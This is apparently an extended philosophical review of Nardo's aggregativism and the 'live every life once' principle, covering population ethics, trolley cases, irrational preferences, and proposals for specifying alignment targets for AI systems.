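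If they do, the lottery planner gets other cases wrong. If ε is one in 100,000 and the population is 8 billion, the planner treats one torture victim and 80,000 as equally bad, since both risks count as ε. And once somebody is suffering such a life, the risk is no longer zero, so the special value of zero doesn't protect anyone else, and the planner thinks a second victim makes the outcome no worse.

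The commenter who invented Amy and Bobby also objected more generally that, behind Harsanyi's veil, the utilitarian choice maximises everyone's expected welfare, so any departure from it is worse in expectation for everyone. For example, with *T* at a million times *b* and a population of two million, refusing the policy lowers each person's expected welfare by about *b*/2. Nardo can answer that a person who would refuse this gamble isn't trying to maximise expected welfare. But the case for refusing then depends on trusting an attitude to small risks that may be no more than imprecision.

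Nardo thinks LELO is stricter than the lottery because people easily dismiss a small chance of torture, but nobody could dismiss torture they were certain to undergo, however many pleasant lives came afterwards. The writer Brian Tomasik has used a similar thought experiment to argue that small benefits to any number of people can't compensate for extreme suffering. Crisp's reaction to the torture in his own version suggests the same.

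This verdict doesn't fit well with discounting, though. Nardo describes the combined life as torture followed by many slightly improved lives, so the torture comes first, where it counts most. Suppose the victim is born later. At a discount rate of 1%, the tiny benefits to everyone else are together worth about 1.8*b*. If *T* is still a million times *b*, the torture counts for less than that once 17 lives come before it, and the planner adopts the policy. So the discount rate that blocks the repugnant conclusion also permits the torture of almost anyone. Nardo's prudent human would never accept extreme suffering for a small gain, so they can't be discounting the combined life at a constant rate.

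### Variety and tradition

*Population ethics and the value of variety* starts from the same comparison between populations and lifespans. Two years at happiness 1 seem obviously better than one year at 1.01, which favours adding up happiness across years. But the post reports that this intuition weakens if you imagine taking an amnesia pill after each year. Someone who forgets the past will repeat it, and repetition seems worth less than something new. Similarly, ten equally happy people seem more valuable if they are all different than if they are exactly alike.

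Nardo then distinguishes between kinds of good. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. This is more doubtful for watching a great film, and a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again has suffered something horrible. Nardo suggests that repeatable pleasures may simply add up, while other goods add up only if they vary. Many lives barely worth living would then be a better option if each were interestingly different.

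Nardo replied that LELO already explains this. If a self-interested person wants variety over time, a LELO planner will want variety between people, and so will prefer that Alice and Bob read different books. Likewise, if people value keeping one religion through life, the planner will prefer that Alice and Bob share a religion. Nardo counts it as an advantage that LELO can give weight to both diversity and tradition, while total and average utilitarianism can give weight to neither.

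Another commenter in the thread asked why outside evaluations of variety should matter, using the example of a choice between rescuing 11 identical people and 10 different ones. The identical people could argue that there is one more of them, and that each of their lives seems just as valuable to the person living it. Their situation also differs from that of one person who lives the same life 11 times with amnesia. That person would object to the amnesia and the repetition, whereas the 11 probably don't much mind having copies. The post's author replied that identical people might value themselves less, and that 100 of them might prefer to save the one person who was different, but allowed that not everyone would share this intuition.

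The objection is serious for LELO. Someone who reads *Moby Dick* twice misses the chance to read something else, but Alice and Bob miss nothing if they each read it once. Only the imagined person who lives both lives is bored, and a memory wipe would remove that boredom. Tradition is an even more awkward case. If a preference for staying married to one person were carried over to society in the same way as religion, it would be better for Alice and Bob to have the same spouse.

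### Adding good lives and bad lives

Many people think it would be wrong to create someone who is sure to be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create someone who is sure to be happy. Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* illustrates the second half of this asymmetry with a choice about whether to create Joy, who would lead a happy life and whose existence would affect nobody else. It seems permissible not to create her, even if creating her would take only the press of a button.

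A commenter asked whether aggregativism, like total and average utilitarianism, is incompatible with the asymmetry. Some person-affecting views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, accommodate the asymmetry better. In *The asymmetry*, for example, Bader uses such a view to explain one half of the asymmetry and a requirement of structural consistency to establish the other.

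Nardo agreed that the utilitarian rules don't reliably match the intuition. Total utilitarians want to add good lives as well as avoid bad ones. Average utilitarians want to add any life above the existing average and avoid any below it, so adding a happy child can count as a loss and adding a miserable one as a gain. If the planner maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, adding a life never improves the outcome, but adding a bad life is wrong only if it is worse than the worst existing one.

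For LELO, Nardo imagined a self-interested Alice who expects 80 comfortable and fulfilling years. She would probably pay to gain five more years of ecstatic joy, or to avoid five more years of horrendous torture. Nardo guessed that people are somewhat more averse to misery than eager for joy, perhaps by 70 to 30. A LELO planner would have the same imbalance when deciding whether to create new people.

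This gives bad lives more weight than good ones, but it still makes failing to create Joy a loss. Changing the ratio wouldn't help unless Alice stopped wanting more good years. When Alice buys extra years, she already exists and will enjoy them, whereas nobody misses out if Joy is never created. LELO removes that difference by supposing that one person will live every life, so that person misses out whenever a happy person is not created.

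## Replacing maximisation with a model of human choice

Nardo lists seven advantages of aggregativism in descending order of importance. The first concerns how the planner chooses, while better verdicts on hard cases come sixth. A utilitarian planner chooses with argmax, which will pick any option if its utility is high enough. Nardo thinks the aggregative rule is less likely to "go off the rails" because it replaces argmax with Π, the model of human choice. The three posts belong to Nardo's sequence *Game Theory without Argmax*, whose aim is to model agents without utility functions or maximisation and to apply the results to AI safety.

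### Two guarantees

Let *g* be any assignment of personal outcomes to options, and *f* any assignment of social outcomes. Nardo derives two properties of the rule that permits the options in Π(ζ∘*f*):

- If a human would never choose option *x*, whatever the personal outcomes, then the planner may never choose *x*, whatever the social outcomes. That is, if *x* ∉ Π(*g*) for every *g*, then *x* ∉ Π(ζ∘*f*) for every *f*.
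- If a human might always choose *x*, then the planner always may. That is, if *x* ∈ Π(*g*) for every *g*, then *x* ∈ Π(ζ∘*f*) for every *f*.

The proof is that ζ∘*f* sends each option to a personal outcome, so it is one of the *g*'s, and whatever holds for every *g* holds for it.

Neither property depends on ζ, so even if someone defines the combined life badly, the planner will not do anything that no human would do, such as torturing an innocent person, which is Nardo's example. The first property also rules out impossible acts and those the philosopher Bernard Williams called "unthinkable", which a person would not even consider. For the second property, Nardo suggests doing nothing.

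Argmax has no such guarantees. Suppose *u* ranks the social outcome *s*⁺ above *s*⁻. For any non-empty set *A* of options, let *f* send every option in *A* to *s*⁺ and every other option to *s*⁻. Then argmax(*u*∘*f*) is exactly *A*. The utilitarian may therefore torture if *A* contains torture, and must act if *A* excludes doing nothing. Nardo connects the second case with the complaint that utilitarianism is too demanding, since it could oblige someone to give away their income or spend their life on esoteric research.

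A badly chosen *u* can also make any option permissible without a change of context. For any context *f* and option *x*, if *u* equals 1 for the outcome *f*(*x*) and 0 for every other outcome, the utilitarian may choose *x*, however ludicrous it is.

The construction with *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ assumes that any option could lead to any outcome. But a social outcome presumably includes whether anyone is tortured. If nobody is tortured in *s*⁺, torturing someone cannot lead to *s*⁺. A utilitarian who gives torture a large negative value will choose it only when the alternatives are worse. This is less alarming than the proof suggests, though it falls short of an absolute prohibition.

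A more serious weakness of the guarantees is that few options may qualify for them. Suppose that, under Π, people always choose finding a dollar over drowning in a swamp, whichever options lead to the dollar. Then they will choose any given option when it alone leads to the dollar, and refuse it when it leads to the swamp and another option leads to the dollar, so no option is always forbidden or always permitted. Doing nothing, for example, is not always permitted, because nobody would do it if it led to drowning and getting up led to a dollar.

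The first guarantee is therefore empty unless there are acts that people would rather die than commit. Even then it may fail, because under LELO the alternative to one act of torture could be millions of lifetimes of agony. Someone who would die before torturing a stranger might still do it to prevent that much suffering, and a single exception removes the guarantee.

### The trolley and the footbridge

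In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Under Harsanyi's lottery over the six people, diverting the trolley means a 1/6 chance of death and leaving it alone means a 5/6 chance. Most people would choose to divert it, so the aggregative planner diverts it, as a utilitarian would.

In the footbridge case, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a large man into its path, killing him. A utilitarian who counts deaths will push him. Nardo thinks an aggregative planner probably won't, because most humans would refrain from murder even if it improved their own odds of survival.

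If personal outcomes include only who lives and who dies, the human faces the same two lotteries in both cases. The different verdicts must therefore come from Π depending on the act itself. A Π that maximises personal utility, as Nardo's theorem requires, cannot depend on the act in this way.

It is also odd behaviour for a self-interested person. Somebody who cares only about their own fate should prefer a 5/6 chance of survival to a 1/6 chance. Taking the pusher's guilt into account doesn't make the behaviour much less odd. With seven people in the lottery, pushing brings a 1/7 chance of death and a 1/7 chance of living with the guilt, compared with a 5/7 chance of death if nobody is pushed.

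So the modelled human must already have a moral objection to killing, and "self-interested" must mean thinking about one's own prospects while keeping ordinary inhibitions. Nardo seems to intend this, having replied to a commenter that a moral theory should be "exactly as consequentialist as self-interested humans are", and that the same goes for bias towards inaction. The framework then needs no list of moral constraints, because the modelled human already has them.

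But a model of human choice also copies everything else about the human. A person who won't push the man may also refuse to give a life-saving injection because they hate needles. A modeller who keeps the refusal to push but removes the aversion to needles must have some other moral view that tells them apart. If the modeller keeps both, the planner will let people die to avoid giving an injection.

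### What a planner can compute

Nardo's third advantage is that aggregativism takes account of what a planner is able to do. Suppose the planner must write a string of 1,000 bits. The result is great if the string encodes a valid proof of a given mathematical statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is okay if the string is all zeros, and bad otherwise. Checking a string is easy, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰¹. If one is a valid proof, utilitarianism requires the planner to enter it, and entering all zeros is wrong. A self-interested human with little hope of finding a proof would enter all zeros to be safe, so an aggregative planner may do the same.

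The argument assumes that the planner is a physical system and that no physical machine can efficiently solve NP-complete problems, a class that includes searching for short proofs. Nardo similarly notes that most people can't reliably jump 45 cm rather than 46 cm. A utilitarian rule can still require exactly 45 cm, but the aggregative rule never permits one height while forbidding the other, because Π never includes one without the other.

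Utilitarians usually reply that utilitarianism is an account of what makes an act right, and that a planner can use some other procedure to decide what to do. Nardo credits this reply to a 1971 paper by R. E. Bales. On this view, supplying the proof would be best, but a planner who can't find it can sensibly enter zeros. Nardo calls this a fair point but still sees an advantage in aggregativism, because its rule can guide a limited planner directly.

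That advantage becomes a drawback when the planner is more capable than the human in the model. Suppose an AI system has found the proof. If no human could have found it, the string lies outside Π(ζ∘*f*), and the rule forbids the system from submitting it. The same would apply to a useful drug that no chemist would have thought of. One could model a human with the system's knowledge, but that would no longer be an ordinary human.

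To model human choice, Π would also need a description of the problem as an input. It currently takes only the whole function *g*, which pairs every option with its outcome, and somebody who could read all those pairs would see the winning string at once. People fail because they receive a description instead, and two descriptions of the same function can lead them to different choices.

### Where the detail goes

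A good rule for social choice must specify which outcomes are valuable, how valuable they are, and how to handle uncertainty and distant consequences. Argmax is a very simple operation, so a utilitarian must put nearly all of this detail into *u*, whereas an aggregative planner can divide it between ζ and Π. Π describes how people choose in every personal situation, so it already contains a lot about what they value, and ζ can be as simple as placing lives end to end.

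The planner still needs an accurate Π, which Nardo counts as one of two main objections to aggregativism. Nardo answers that Π is easier to learn about than *u*. Which options a person might choose is a natural fact, so researchers can study it with experiments, economic models and brain imaging. Planners can also ask what they themselves would choose, although people often predict their own reactions badly.

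Personal outcomes are also easier to think about than numbers. A planner who learns that two societies score 540 and 450 can't tell whether the difference is large enough to justify violating property rights. But the planner will have strong feelings about a society of a billion healthy and a billion sick people if it is presented as their own even chance of being healthy or sick.

But calling Π a natural fact leaves some evaluative choices open. Somebody must decide whose behaviour to model and how unlikely a choice can be and still count as one a person "might" make. Evidence is also scarcest for choices between combined lives, where LELO most depends on it.

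Total utilitarianism needs only a personal utility function *v* and an instruction to add it up across people, and a utilitarian could try to infer *v* from the same data on human choices. Nardo replies that if people are irrational, there may be no such *v* to infer. The claim about complexity therefore depends partly on human irrationality.

### What the posts propose for AI

Nardo says little about AI directly. Nardo argues that *u* is so complex that designing a superintelligent system by specifying a suitable utility function is infeasible, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on the hidden complexity of wishes in a footnote. Nardo also suggests training a deep neural network on a large dataset of human choices to predict what people would choose in new situations. *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles* lists neural-network parameters among the things a planner might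 choose, so the rule could apply to the design of an AI system as well as to its actions.

The most detailed suggestion concerns ζ and uses a language model to combine lives. The planner first describes each person's life in words, for instance "Alice lives a happy life as a successful doctor with a loving family." The planner then runs a model such as GPT-3 on each description, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and averages them into a single list of numbers, *v*\*. The planner then searches for a text to which the model assigns a fairly high probability and whose activations are close to *v*\*, and decides as if about to live the life it describes. This version matches average utilitarianism only if personal utility is a linear probe, roughly a weighted sum of the activations.

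The last step could easily leave out what happens to a minority. If one person in a million suffers torture, their description moves the average by only a millionth of the distance between their activations and everyone else's. The search would probably return the same pleasant life as before.

Training a network to predict choices has a different problem, because the two guarantees would apply to the network and not to the people it imitates. If the network wrongly predicts that somebody might choose torture in one strange situation, torture is no longer always forbidden. Under LELO, the network would constantly have to predict choices in situations unlike any in its training data.

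Nardo's distrust of maximisation also appears in comments on QACI, an alignment scheme by Tamsin Leake. As Nardo understood it, an ideal reasoner predicts how a trusted person would answer after a very long chain of consultations, and an AI system then maximises the utility function given in the answer. Nardo asked why the system shouldn't take its actions directly from the predicted answers, which wouldn't involve combining lives, and called this the most "human-like" version because the system would maximise only if the person asked it to.

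Nardo does not appear to have returned to LELO as a goal for AI systems since 2024. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, divides specifying such a goal into three steps: a high-level idea, a detailed specification that other people can debate, and an encoding that developers can use in training. For Constitutional AI, one of Juggins's examples, Anthropic started with the idea of a helpful and harmless model, spelled it out in a list of principles, and used those principles to generate and rank training examples. Nardo's posts contain the idea and a mathematical outline of the specification, but no encoding. Nardo also doesn't say in them whose choices to collect or how to describe a hundred billion consecutive lives to a network.

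Juggins also asks how a target will change over time. If developers trained Π once and kept it, the AI system would keep applying the habits and scruples of the people in the original dataset. If they kept retraining Π, it would gradually come to reflect the system's own influence on people.

### Irrational humans

Nardo considers inherited irrationality the most severe objection to aggregativism. Suppose people prefer policy B to A, C to B, and A to C. A planner who inherited these preferences would accept a small loss to move from A to B, another to move to C, and a third to return to A, and so end up worse off than when they started. Philosophers call this a money pump. It can't happen to a planner who maximises *u*, because if *u* is higher for B than A and higher for C than B, it must be higher for C than A.

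People also have gaps in their preferences, abandon their own plans, and respond to how a choice is worded. Some of their choices between two options depend on what else is available, though Nardo has since questioned whether this is always a mistake. In Nardo's example, someone chooses a dinner party over a walk with a friend, but takes the walk when staying home alone is also possible. We could think of this person as an introvert and an extrovert striking a bargain, with the third option changing what counts as a fair compromise. Nardo didn't apply the example to social planning, where it would mean that adding a policy the planner doesn't choose could change which of the others the planner picks.

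Nardo's defence is that people get by despite their inconsistencies, so an aggregative planner should be about as hard to exploit as a typical human. This is less reassuring when the planner governs a society, because many more people would gain from exploiting its inconsistencies than from exploiting one ordinary person's. An AI system that makes millions of decisions would also give them many more chances.

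### Rational preferences or actual ones

Gustav, Fryxell's colleague and very probably the economist Gustav Alexandrie, asked why anyone should combine Harsanyi's lottery or LELO with a model of actual behaviour. He argued that morality concerns the preferences we ought to have, and that it presumably doesn't require us to be irrational. The preferences we ought to have are therefore rational, and rational preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. For this argument, the axioms only need to be correct as principles of rationality, even if nobody satisfies them in practice.

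Nardo agreed that human behaviour is irrational but wanted principles of social choice that could cope with that. Irrationality is also a problem for utilitarians, who need personal utilities to add or average, because irrational people may not have any. Utilitarians could correct people's preferences and then extract a utility function, but an aggregativist could make the same correction and then run LELO. Nardo was wary of this correction, and asked how alien the corrected human would be and why it should have any moral authority.

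This worry comes from Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Many philosophers have tried to define what is good for someone as what they would want if they were better informed and more rational. Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to improve a person, that the choice between them looks arbitrary, and that we can always ask whether we would endorse what the improved version wants. Nardo concludes that Π should describe realistic people.

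Modelling realistic people doesn't entirely avoid Carlsmith's objection, though. No real person matches the human in LELO, who is self-interested, expects to live through all of history, and can somehow grasp that prospect well enough to choose. Modellers who try to work out what this person would want will have to make some of the same arbitrary choices.

Gustav replied that he had no great answers to Nardo's questions about authority. He found it plausible that moral views must satisfy the axioms if there are objective facts about what we ought to do. He thought this was less clear if there are no such facts, but that any moral view would then be hard to justify. He thought he and Nardo were close to a fundamental disagreement. Another commenter noted that McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas had generalised Harsanyi's theorem without the usual rationality axioms. Their version still needs a weaker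 axiom related to independence, which the commenter found hard to motivate.

Alexandrie's *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) defends total utilitarianism without requiring the planner to imagine a combined life. It assumes that a person's lifetime well-being is the sum of their utility at each moment, then derives the utilitarian ranking of societies from weak axioms of anonymity and dominance. It argues that these axioms avoid the main ethical objections to earlier derivations. Nardo's doubts about human rationality don't directly threaten axioms about how to rank societies, but they do bear on the starting assumption, because it relies on the numerical measure of well-being that Nardo hopes to do without.

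### How much rationality to add

Nardo describes a trade-off with realistic human behaviour at one extreme and argmax at the other. Making Π more rational protects the planner from human mistakes but makes the chooser more alien. If Π maximises a personal utility *v*, the money pumps disappear, but both guarantees disappear too, because one can repeat the construction with *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ using a better and a worse personal outcome. The planner must then push the man off the footbridge and supply the 1,000-bit proof.

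If *v* also meets the combination condition in Nardo's theorem, the planner makes the same choices as a utilitarian. Under LELO, a perfectly consistent person may still fail that condition by wanting variety or discounting the future. The planner still benefits from learning about value from people's choices.

As a compromise, let *F* be a set of acts that the modelled human refuses to commit in any circumstances, and let Π choose whatever maximises *v* among the remaining options. This planner never commits an act in *F*, so they won't push the man if that act belongs to *F*. Within a fixed set of options, their preferences are also transitive. But a utilitarian can adopt the same restriction and maximise *u* over the options outside *F*. The aggregative planner's only remaining advantage on this point is a way to decide what belongs in *F*, by asking what people would never do, and the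 results depend on how sound people's scruples are.
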